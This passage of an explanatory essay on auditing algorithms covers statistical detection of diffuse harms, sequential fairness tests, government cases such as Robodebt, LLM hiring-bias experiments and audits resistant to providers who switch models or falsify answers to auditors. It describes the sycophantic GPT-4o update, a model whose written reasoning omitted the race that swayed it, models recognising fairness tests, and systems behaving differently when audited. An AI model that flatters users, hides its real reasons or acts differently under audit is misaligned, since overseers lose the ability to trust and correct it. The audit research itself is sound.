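Competition between advertisers can also produce a gap. Kallus and colleagues cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which fewer women than men saw an advertisement for careers in science and technology. Lambrecht and Tucker found that young women are a valuable audience for other advertisers, so reaching them costs more. A system that tries to get the most views for its money could therefore show the advertisement mainly to men.

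In March 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. The settlement did not restrict how Facebook's own software delivered the advertisements, which was the problem Ali and his co-authors had found. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Facebook's owner Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements. Its new system compares the people who see an advertisement with everyone in the eligible audience, and adjusts delivery to reduce differences by sex and by race, which it estimates using BISG.

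*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), by Imana and co-authors, found that the system reduced differences between groups but increased the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because it measured how evenly Meta distributed views, not how many people saw the advertisement. A platform can therefore satisfy such a rule partly by showing an opportunity to fewer people.

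These audits could measure the disparity without finding anyone who had missed an advertisement. But even a complete record of who saw a job advertisement would not show which of the people who missed it would have applied and got the job. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms, and only 12 concerned advertising.

### Small harms to millions of people

A system can do a lot of damage without making anyone's experience noticeably worse. Suppose 10% of people miss a bill payment in a given month, and using a financial assistant raises this to 10.1%. If 10 million people use the assistant, 1,010,000 of them will miss a payment that month instead of 1,000,000. The assistant has caused 10,000 extra missed payments, assuming it prevented none, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that it caused any particular user's missed payment is about 1%.

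To detect the increase, an auditor needs to compare users with similar people who don't use the assistant. If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. With rates of 10% and 10.1%, each group needs about 1.4 million people.

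The same number of extra cases is much easier to detect if the cases occur in a smaller group that the auditor can identify in advance.

| Who suffers the 10,000 extra cases | Rate without the assistant | Rate with it | People needed in each comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million users | 10% | 10.1% | 1.4 million |
| 1 million users | 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 100,000 users | 10% | 20% | 200 |

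Some harms therefore look thinly spread only because the records omit a characteristic the victims share. If the assistant gives bad advice mainly to people with irregular incomes, an auditor who knows which users have irregular incomes may need to study only a few hundred of them to detect the harm. Small harms can also accumulate for the same people, as rejections did for some pymetrics applicants. An auditor could detect this by following individuals over time. But if everyone faces the same extra risk, there is no smaller group to find.

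A large sample is not enough if the groups differ in other ways. People who choose to use a financial assistant may already be worse at paying bills, and a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would look the same as the harm. The company could avoid this by choosing at random who gets the assistant, but an outside auditor usually can't. Even if the company divided all 10 million people equally between the two groups, it would have less than an 80% chance of detecting an increase in missed payments smaller than about 0.05 points. A 0.05-point increase would mean about 5,000 extra missed payments if everyone used the assistant.

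### Would better data solve these problems?

Better record-keeping could largely solve the problem of missing race data. A company could ask applicants their race and hide the answers from whoever makes the decision, but many people decline to answer when the question is voluntary. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the tax study, says in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that some agencies' response rates have plummeted. Even at pymetrics, too few applicants stated their race for researchers to test many of the positions.

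Auditors can infer some of the missing demographic data where the rules allow it, but New York City's hiring law does not. In the United States, they can infer race from names and addresses because names and neighbourhoods differ by race and the census records this. A name and address reveal much less about a person's disability or sexual orientation, so an auditor who needs that information would probably have to ask people for it.

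A useful rule for advertisements would require platforms to record who was eligible to see each ad and who saw it, and to give auditors the totals for each group. That would make disparities much easier to detect, but people still wouldn't know which opportunities they had missed. The equivalent rule for thinly spread harms would require companies to run randomised comparisons and report the results. Nobody could identify the 10,000 users who missed a payment because of the assistant from any record, since nobody can observe what each would have done without it.

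Defenders of outcome audits can reply that statistics can show harm to a population without identifying individual victims. Elzayn and colleagues never identified which taxpayers would have avoided an IRS audit under a fairer system, yet the agency accepted their general findings and changed how it selects returns. Doctors can likewise establish that a vaccine raises the risk of a heart condition without knowing which patients would have developed it anyway.

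This reply works if the data include the people the system passed over, the comparison group is similar enough, and the effect is large enough to detect. If group membership is uncertain, the range of possible gaps must also exclude zero. The tax study met these conditions because the IRS had a return from everyone who filed, whether or not it audited them, and the disparity was large. For an advertisement, an employer's own records would not meet the first condition, because they leave out the people who never saw it.

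The reply is also better suited to changing a system than to compensating people. A court asking whether the assistant probably caused a particular missed payment would have to answer no for all 1,010,000 users, because the chance is only 1% in each case. A regulator could instead fine the company for the estimated 10,000 extra cases, or a legislature could let all 1,010,000 users claim 1% of their losses. Neither would need to know who the 10,000 were, but someone would first have to run the comparison with 1.4 million people in each group.

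## How quickly must feedback arrive?

An auditor can have the right data about the right people and still report too late to help them. The delay between the first harmful decision and a remedy has four parts:

total delay = time to collect enough cases + time for outcomes to appear + time until someone looks + time until someone acts

When a system makes more decisions, only the wait for cases gets shorter. The other waits stay the same length, so a busier system harms more people during them.

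### Waiting for enough cases

Suppose a tool approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, and decides 40 cases a month in each. The sample-size formula from the financial-assistant example, with the same 80% chance of detection and 5% risk of a false alarm, gives 170 cases per group, which take a little over four months to collect. If the rates are 60% and 55%, the auditor has to wait more than three years.

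| Approval rates | Cases needed per group | Time at 40 cases a month | Extra refusals in the worse-treated group by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 170 | 4.2 months | 25 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,529 | 3.2 years | 76 |
| 60% and 59% | 37,781 | 79 years | 378 |

If the tool decides 160 cases a month in the better-treated group and still only 40 in the other, the waits fall to about 2.7 months, two years and 49 years.

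Smaller gaps harm more people before anyone can detect them. A gap a third as wide takes nine times as many cases to detect, so about three times as many people are harmed in the meantime.

In a large system, collecting enough data to detect harm rarely takes longer than acting on it. If a tool decided 40,000 cases a month in each group, the five-point gap would be detectable in little more than a day, after the same 76 extra refusals. If the company then took a month to act, there would be another 2,000 extra refusals.

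### Waiting for outcomes

An auditor can measure selection rates as soon as the tool decides, but repayment takes longer. If a lender counts any default within two years, the auditor can't confirm that even the first loan avoided default until 24 months have passed, so a four-month wait becomes 28 months. The auditor could instead count missed payments in the first 60 days. This is faster, but missed payments are a proxy for default and may mislead as health costs did.

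*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a test for harmful changes that works on any black-box model. The test can use true outcomes that arrive late, but it still has to wait for them. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan's AI research group, instead estimates the model's errors when true outcomes are unavailable, and adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for bad estimates. In its experiments, this kept false alarms under control despite imperfect estimates. Relying on estimates is probably riskier in a fairness audit, because they may be least accurate for groups the lender has seldom approved.

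### Checking after every case

If an auditor runs the usual significance test every month and stops at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly flagging a fair system grows with each test. The chance is 5% for a single test, but about 19% for ten evenly spaced tests, each using all the data collected so far.

Sequential tests, like the one that Dai and colleagues ran on vaccine reports, allow for repeated checking. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe such a test as a game. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. In each round, they see one decision from each group, and their wealth changes as follows:

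new wealth = old wealth × [1 + *λ*(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁)]

*Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the decisions on the two people, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The stake *λ* lies between −½ and ½, and the auditor must set it before seeing the decisions.

With a stake of 0.2, wealth grows by 20% if the tool approves only the person from the first group, shrinks by 20% if it approves only the person from the second, and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same approval rate, gains and losses are equally likely and average wealth stays at 1. If the rates are 60% and 45%, gains happen in 33% of rounds and losses in 18%, so wealth typically grows by about 2% a round.

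The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. The chance of a false alarm stays at or below α however often the auditor checks. If many auditors bet against fair systems and each stops on reaching 20, their average wealth can't rise above 1 in a fair game, so at most one in twenty can ever reach 20.

At 2% growth a round, the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 rounds, or just under four months at 40 cases a month. But the right stake depends on the gap. For rates of 60% and 55%, a stake of 0.1 takes about 1,170 rounds, while a stake of 0.2 takes more than 22,000 because the losses nearly cancel the gains. Since the auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues use a formula that starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each round. They prove that the average wait grows roughly with 1/gap²,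 as in an ordinary test, but the limit they prove is very loose. For a 15-point gap, it guarantees an average of no more than about 43,000 rounds.

The betting method was tested on models trained on credit-card, census and health-insurance records. It was compared with a permutation test, run on each new batch of cases, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. Repeating this test without correction gave far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error rate with each batch fixed this when the model stayed the same, but the corrected test was usually slower than betting. Betting also kept false alarms within the limit when the data over-represented some regions of the country, as long as the auditor knew how the sampling worked. It took longer to detect unfairness in that data, however.

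### Small excesses and many groups

A regulator may allow a small gap. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) audits neural networks that predict who earns over $50,000, with a tolerance of five percentage points and at most 4,000 queries. It uses a different sequential test, which has no guaranteed error rates.

On two networks with a gap of 17 points between men and women, the test found the violation after about 200 queries on average. On two others with a gap of nine points, it took about 2,400 queries, and 25% to 30% of the runs reached no conclusion. The smaller gap was harder to detect because it exceeded the tolerance by only four points, compared with 12 for the larger one.

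An ordinary test that used all 4,000 queries gave the right answer for the nine-point gap in at least 95% of runs. Stopping early saves queries, but it may produce no answer when the gap is near the legal limit. Giving the auditor the networks' raw scores instead of only yes or no cut the 2,400 queries to about 700, but the test then measured a gap in average scores, which the rule does not limit.

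Auditors often have many groups or jobs to watch at once. The standard method runs a separate bet on each and raises the threshold in proportion to their number, so with ten jobs one bet has to reach 200 instead of 20. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, examine two ways to combine the bets:

- Multiplying the wealths works well when many jobs have a small problem. If each of ten bets has reached only 1.4, their product is about 29, which is enough for an alarm.
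- Averaging works well when one job has a big problem. If one bet has reached 200 and the other nine have fallen to 0.5, the average is above 20, but the product is only 0.4.

Their proposed test takes the average of these two figures, and it was nearly as fast as the better method in each of their experiments. One experiment used a model that reads medical images, with the images divided into ten groups by scan type and body part. The model's average error was at least five points in eight groups, and multiplying detected this sooner than the standard method. After the researchers corrected every group except colon endoscopy, averaging was faster.

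This could help with the problem of pooling jobs. Each bet can go in either direction, so the opposite disparities in the invented warehouse and office jobs would both add evidence instead of cancelling. But an alarm would show only that at least one job has a disparity, not which one. Multiplying is valid only if the jobs' results are independent, and pymetrics reused people's game results when they applied to several jobs.

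### When the model changes before the audit ends

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in about a year. At that pace, an audit that needed 38 months of cases would span about 16 versions.

An auditor who restarts the test with every new version of the model might never reach a verdict. With a test based on betting, the auditor can instead audit the service, whichever model runs it, and let evidence accumulate across versions. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the test still detected the unfairness without exceeding its limit on false alarms.

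These tests can guarantee detection only if a gap persists. Suppose a version with a 15-point gap runs for two and a half months, at 40 cases a month. With a stake of 0.2, the auditor's wealth typically reaches about 7. If the next version is fair, the wealth drifts down again, although this does nothing for the people the unfair version refused.

If the company keeps the old version and its inputs, an auditor with black-box access can run thousands of cases through it in a few hours. The auditor then doesn't have to wait for cases, at least for harms that show up in the outputs. An auditor can also compare a new version with the old one as soon as the company releases it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) looks for such changes with a statistical test based on betting. A change isn't necessarily a harm, but the auditor can use it to decide where to look.

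### How long it has taken in practice

Three government systems and one chatbot show how long the later stages can take.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk model to choose childcare-benefit claims for checks. Officials often stopped payments and demanded back tens of thousands of euros over minor errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, then compared it with the benefits they had received each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits, seemed to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year and so to owe money. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to find discrepancies in unemployment claims, and accused people of fraud, often with no human review.

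| Case | Start | First warning | Who noticed | Official action | Did anyone need the internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | 2014 | Parents and a lawyer; the national ombudsman backed them in 2017 | In 2020 officials withdrew the model and the government promised compensation | Not to find the wrongful demands, but they helped show that the model used nationality |
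| Robodebt | Pilot in 2015, full launch in 2016 | 2014 | Government lawyers; recipients from late 2016 | In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone | No, the averaging rule was simple and widely known |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | By early 2015 | Claimants and their lawyers | In 2015 the state stopped fully automated fraud findings; refunds followed | No, staff rechecked the case files |
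| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Before launch | Some of OpenAI's testers, then users | OpenAI changed its instructions to the model on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day | Not to notice the problem, but knowledge of the training helped explain it |

In the government cases, the evidence existed years before anyone with authority acted on it. Michigan later reviewed about 22,000 of its automated fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. At that rate, a clerk who checked 20 random cases in the first month could have expected to find 18 or 19 mistakes. The state needed someone to make a check like this more than it needed a better statistical test or any knowledge of the software.

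Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that departmental lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way would not be lawful without a change in legislation. Faster monitoring could not have helped much while officials were ignoring that advice.

OpenAI's response was much faster, partly because anyone using ChatGPT could see the flattery and the company could restore the previous version within about a day. But OpenAI also had evidence before the launch, because some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. It launched the model anyway because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial had enough users, but whether they liked the model was the wrong measure, since people may like a model that flatters them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's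 audience at 500 million people a week, so even a four-day mistake reached many of them.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, 24 of which organisations had abandoned. Organisations abandoned consumer products faster than systems they used on people who might not know about them. When a court or regulator had to force an organisation to stop, it took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to secure a settlement over cuts to their clients' home care. Publicity could work much faster. Oregon had used a tool to screen child-welfare calls for four years, but dropped it two weeks after a news report about it. The sample consists of well-documented cases, so it can't show how long a typical harmful system lasts.

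### When is it acceptable to find out late?

Finding a harm late is easiest to accept when the harm is reversible, compensable, and repeated. If it is reversible, someone can restore what a person lost, and if it is compensable, money can make up for the rest. If it is repeated in many small cases, evidence builds up before the total damage is large, and a correction protects everyone who comes later.

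The British exam grades of 2020 came close to meeting all three. An algorithm had adjusted teachers' assessments, students protested, and the exam boards replaced the grades. But a harm that could be reversed often stays in place. Johnson and colleagues found that when organisations abandoned an algorithm they had already used, they usually did not reconsider the earlier decisions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others got nothing.

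Refunds also don't cover all the harm a wrong debt can do to someone who can't pay it. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each wrongly accused family, but some had lost their homes by then. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when making people pay for harm afterwards is enough. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules on four points: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each approach costs to administer.

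Suppose a company could spend $500,000 to remove a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, so the precaution is worth buying. But if the company has only $20 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is $200,000. If there is only an even chance that the victims would sue, the figure drops to $100,000. The company can expect to save money by taking the risk, even if it knows exactly how large the risk is.

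Slow detection weakens the incentive further. Victims who don't know that an algorithm affected them won't sue, and a company may have closed before a harm comes to light. In a 1983 draft of the same article, Shavell concluded that activities posing significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained. But *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) argues that regulators lack perfect information, so neither regulation nor liability is necessarily better, and society generally gains from using both.

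In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer ask which of three kinds of rule a regulator should use. The first sets a required result, such as a limit on pollution. The second requires a particular technology, such as a filter. The third requires companies to analyse their own risks, plan how to control them and keep records that an inspector can check. American food-safety rules are of the third kind, because processors have to identify where contamination could occur and monitor those points.

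Coglianese and Lazer favour regulating results when a regulator can readily measure them, and outcome audits fit this approach. Hiring software often meets the condition, because an auditor can count selections every month. Rules that prescribe technology suit industries in which companies are similar enough for one solution to work everywhere. When companies differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer see more of a case for regulating how companies manage the risk. Results that arrive only after an irreversible harm cannot help prevent it, so the same reasoning supports requiring checks before use. A record without accidents also offers little reassurance about rare harms, because ruling them out takes so many uses.

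A company can follow this approach and still make the wrong decision, as OpenAI did when it overruled its testers. It has since promised to block a launch over behavioural problems even when the numbers look good. For a dangerous product, a regulator would want someone other than the company to have the power to block a launch.

A company can also limit the damage by releasing a system gradually. Releasing an update to 1% of ChatGPT's audience first would still have reached five million people a week, more than enough to detect most common harms while sparing everyone else. This helps only if the harm is limited to the people in the trial. A 1% release would still be too large if one user could cause a disaster with the system.

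Near misses can provide earlier feedback about such dangers. Industries such as aviation collect reports of accidents that almost happened, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already occurred. California's definition also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it. People outside the company are unlikely to see such deception, so it provides a useful warning only if the company looks for it and reports it.

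## Does a system behave the same when it is not being audited?

In many audits, the auditors send a system invented cases and record its answers. The results are useful only if the system would treat a real person the same way. Researchers who test human employers keep the test secret so that recruiters believe the invented applicant is real. Software auditors often can't keep their tests secret, because the company sees their queries and may know who sent them.

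### Paired tests of employers

In a *paired test*, the auditor submits two cases that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. *Fairness and Machine Learning* describes a 1995 study in which pairs of testers visited about 150 car dealerships and used a memorised script to bargain for the same model of car. The dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than their final offers to white men.

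CVs are easier to match than people. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), reports the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues later reanalysed. The three researchers applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of the 108 companies. They sent four pairs of applications for each job, and each pair had one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. They assigned other details, such as signs of age, at random. Within 30 days, employers had contacted roughly 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

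The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, with an expected false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Men and women did equally well on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women. The racial gaps varied little with the outside software that companies used to run their application websites, so screening algorithms probably don't explain the differences between companies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) later graded 97 of the employers by name.

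A paired test detects only a reaction to the sign of group membership, such as a name, and not to other things that are more common in one group. It therefore probably understates the disadvantage that real applicants face. Names can also suggest social class, so even a clear gap leaves some doubt about what the employer was reacting to.

### The same test on language models

An auditor can run this experiment on a language model without waiting for replies. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates matched to real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. They prompted the models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no.

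Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

This is almost exactly what Kline and colleagues found among employers. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split. With *b* pairs favouring one group and *c* favouring the other, the statistic is

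(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here it is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more did so by about 0.4 points, which could be chance given how many models the researchers tested, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias, but they tested only one model from before the reversal.

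The measured gap also depends on what else is in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first gave four openly available models a simple screening task with an instruction not to discriminate, and found racial gaps of about two percentage points or less. They then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. All four models now favoured Black candidates, and Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

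The effect was hard to predict. It disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting Meta's language about diversity, which the researchers suspected was responsible, made little difference. Removing names wouldn't necessarily have helped, because some models also favoured anonymous candidates whose CVs mentioned a historically Black college.

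The researchers found the bias only by comparing the models' decisions, because the models' explanations didn't reveal it. They examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Instructions against bias had failed, so Karvonen and Marks tried to fix the problem by editing the activations of the four open models. They averaged the activations for inputs about each group, found the direction in which the averages differed, and moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tested. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

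### Do the results replicate?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of this experiment. In the closest follow-up, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people together. The researchers had planned to test 36 differences between groups, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

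A result like this could mean that the models are fair or that the test is weak. The researchers planted disparities in some of the rankings to see whether their method would find them. The method reliably detected large disparities but not ones as small as the effects in dispute. For hiring, the researchers later added enough data to rule out a penalty in the rankings as large as one reported in earlier research.

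Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places out of four, which is about as large as the effect of any name. Another apparent effect came from a matching mistake. When the researchers reworded the instructions, Black candidates seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the two groups had been given different applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

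| Test | What the prompt contained | Effect of a Black name on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks, simple version | A CV and an instruction not to discriminate | About 2 points or less |
| Karvonen and Marks, realistic version | The same, plus details of the company | 6 to 9 points in favour for the commercial models, up to 11 for the open ones |
| Gao and colleagues | A job posting and a profile | From 2.1 points against (2023 model) to 3.0 in favour |
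| Vohra and Ravikiran | A profile and minimal instructions | No significant effect (0.2 points against) |

The last row doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, whose models also looked nearly fair with a simple prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't add company descriptions, so they didn't test the claim that such descriptions bring the bias back. Their models also usually recognised the undisguised comparisons as fairness tests, which could affect the answers.

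Research on other groups is similarly mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one Indian study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

An auditor therefore needs to test the product an employer uses, with the employer's prompt. Querying the underlying model directly could produce precise results for conditions that no applicant will face.

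### If the provider changes the model afterwards

Even a test of the right product applies only to the model that answered the queries. Yan and Zhang study a setting where the provider can change the model after the audit. The auditor knows the type of model but not the model itself, and records its answers to a set of queries. The provider may then switch to any other model of the same type, but the new model must give the same answers to those queries because the auditor could repeat them. An audit is *manipulation-proof* if every model the provider could switch to has a gap close to the one the auditor reported.

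An estimate from a random sample can be accurate during an audit and wrong afterward. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of a group of 800 people. An auditor queries 400 of them at random and finds that it approves 240. If this type of model can produce any pattern of answers, the lender can then switch to one that approves the same 240 people and refuses everyone the auditor didn't ask about. Every answer the auditor recorded stays the same, but the approval rate for the whole group falls to 30%.

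To prevent this, the auditor needs a sample that is representative for every model the provider might switch to. Let *H* be the number of possible models. As with many groups, the auditor has to spread the permitted chance of error over all of them, so the formula for an honest provider becomes

*n* ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(4*H*/δ)

Every model that repeats the recorded answers has the same measured gap on the sample. If the sample is representative for all of them, each one's true gap is within ε of that measurement. Yan and Zhang prove that the best strategy needs at most on the order of (1/ε²)·ln *H* queries.

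A logarithm grows slowly, but the number of possible models grows exponentially with the number of weights. If each weight takes 16 bits, ten weights allow 2¹⁶⁰ different models. The table again uses a margin of five percentage points and a one-in-twenty chance of error.

| What the provider may do after the audit | Queries per group that are enough |
|---|---|
| Keep the same model | 3,506 |
| Switch to any model with the same structure and ten weights | 92,229 |
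| Switch to any model with the same structure and a trillion weights | About 8.9 quadrillion |

The last figure is far larger than the number of people on Earth, so the formula offers no useful guarantee for a model that size. The formula gives a number of queries that is always enough, but an auditor who chooses queries well might need fewer. Yan and Zhang describe the best possible strategy that doesn't use randomness. For each possible query, the auditor calculates how many more could be needed after either answer, and picks the query with the lowest worst case. The auditor stops when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. This calculation is too slow to be practical. They also propose a faster approximation, which requires training many models of the provider's type. Godinot and colleagues point out that Yan and Zhang tested it only on linear models and small datasets.

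### When a model can fit any data

In their 2024 paper, Godinot and colleagues show that choosing queries well stops helping when a type of model can produce every possible pattern of answers. The gap between two groups' approval rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range with a width of 2. After an audit, the width of the range still open to the provider is

2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

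Suppose there are 10,000 people in each group. The auditor queries 3,500 from each and finds that the model approves 2,100 of them in each group, so the measured gap is zero. The provider could then switch to a model that approves everyone else in group A and nobody else in group B. The approval rates would be 86% and 21%, a gap of 65 percentage points. It could also do the reverse, so the gap could be anywhere from −65 to 65 points, a range of 130 points, or 1.3, as the formula gives.

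The formula includes how many people the auditor queried in each group, but not which ones. When every pattern of answers is possible, the auditor can't use the model's answer about one applicant to infer its answer about anyone else, so no strategy can beat random sampling. To be sure that the gap will stay within five points of the estimate, the auditor has to query 95% of both groups, or 950,000 people out of a million. If the provider is honest, about 3,506 people per group are enough, regardless of the population's size.

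Capacity, meaning how many different patterns of answers a type of model can reproduce, is the clearest formal sense in which complexity makes an outcome audit harder. An auditor who doesn't know the model's type has the same problem even if the model is simple, because they can't rule out any pattern.

Few real models can fit every possible pattern, but Godinot and colleagues' conclusion still holds if a type of model can reproduce any answers to the audited cases while distinguishing the two groups fairly accurately among everyone else. They also tested four common types of model by auditing a random 10% of each dataset and measuring how much the gap could then change. They estimated each type's capacity by how well it could fit random answers.

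On income records for about 22,000 people, linear models could hardly change the gap, but some models based on decision trees could move it across almost the whole range. On the COMPAS data, no type of model had much capacity, and the effect was much smaller. On records for only 395 students, even simple models could fit the data well enough to be hard to audit.

These results show what a provider could do without contradicting its earlier answers, but they don't measure how often providers do it. They apply only if the auditor asks no new questions after the switch. An auditor can measure the new model with a fresh random sample of the same size as the original, 3,506 queries per group. Unannounced repeat audits are therefore a reasonable defence, unless the provider can recognise the auditor and switch back each time.

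### When the audit answers are false

In Yan and Zhang's setup, the provider gives the auditor its real answers, but a less honest provider could answer auditors differently from customers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) observe in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit, which gives platforms time to prepare.

A model provider may need to falsify very few answers to mislead an auditor. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that changing two answers out of 400 can hide one percentage point of disparity between groups of equal size. They also describe a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scams in its advertisement library, then ran those searches itself and deleted the advertisements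 that came up.

If a system behaves differently during an audit, that doesn't prove the company meant to deceive anyone. Facebook's recommendation algorithm changed during a study of political polarisation that Meta was conducting with independent researchers. Whatever the reason for such a change, measurements from that period may not describe how the system normally works.

The auditor can include check queries whose correct answers they already know, perhaps because they asked the same questions earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes a share *r* of its answers and can't recognise the *k* check queries, the chance of catching it is

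1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ

With 20 check queries, a provider that changes two answers in 400 has about a 10% chance of getting caught. If it has to change 40, the chance is 88%. Auditors therefore want to force a dishonest provider to change more answers.

An auditor can also hide which answers it will check. In the protocol that the 2026 paper proposes, the provider first answers many more cases than the auditor will check and commits to those answers. The auditor then collects the ones it wants using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that prevents the provider from learning which ones those are. Godinot and colleagues prove that this forces the provider to falsify substantially more answers to hide the same disparity. The protocol works for any model, but someone has to make the provider take part. The provider could still use a fairer model for the entire set, so the auditor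 would also need answers that the provider gave to ordinary users.

Another defence is to use prior knowledge of the task. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 social-media posts that independent reviewers have labelled as acceptable or harmful, and an unmanipulated moderation system's answers would match 900 of the labels. If the provider changes 60 of the system's correct answers to make two groups look equal, the match rate falls from 90% to 84%, and the auditor may suspect that these aren't the system's normal answers. But changing two correct answers would lower the rate by only 0.2 points, which could easily be ordinary variation.

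The provider must not know what data the auditor will compare its answers with. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider with this information can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, so a public dataset is a poor choice for the comparison. The labels in the auditor's data also need to be accurate. If the reviewers who assigned them share the system's bias, unfair answers will match the labels better than fair ones.

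Auditors can also query a system separately and pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which hospitals, employers and other organisations each query a language model with their own private cases. They share only the number of queries and positive answers for each group. The researchers assume that the provider can't distinguish these queries from ordinary use, which makes it hard for the provider to give auditors special answers.

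This works only if the participants report honestly. In one simulation, two dishonest participants among 22 reported enough false results to make a model with a 23-point gap look fair. The proposed defence limits each participant to a fixed number of queries per round and gives less weight to anyone whose results are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In tests on two datasets, no model with a large or moderate gap passed, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest. Models that were nearly fair remained hard to judge because a small error could change the result.

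Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper cites methods that let a company prove its model was fair on the cases it received in actual use, without revealing the model. These methods generally need the company's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation.

### Why real decisions are harder to fake

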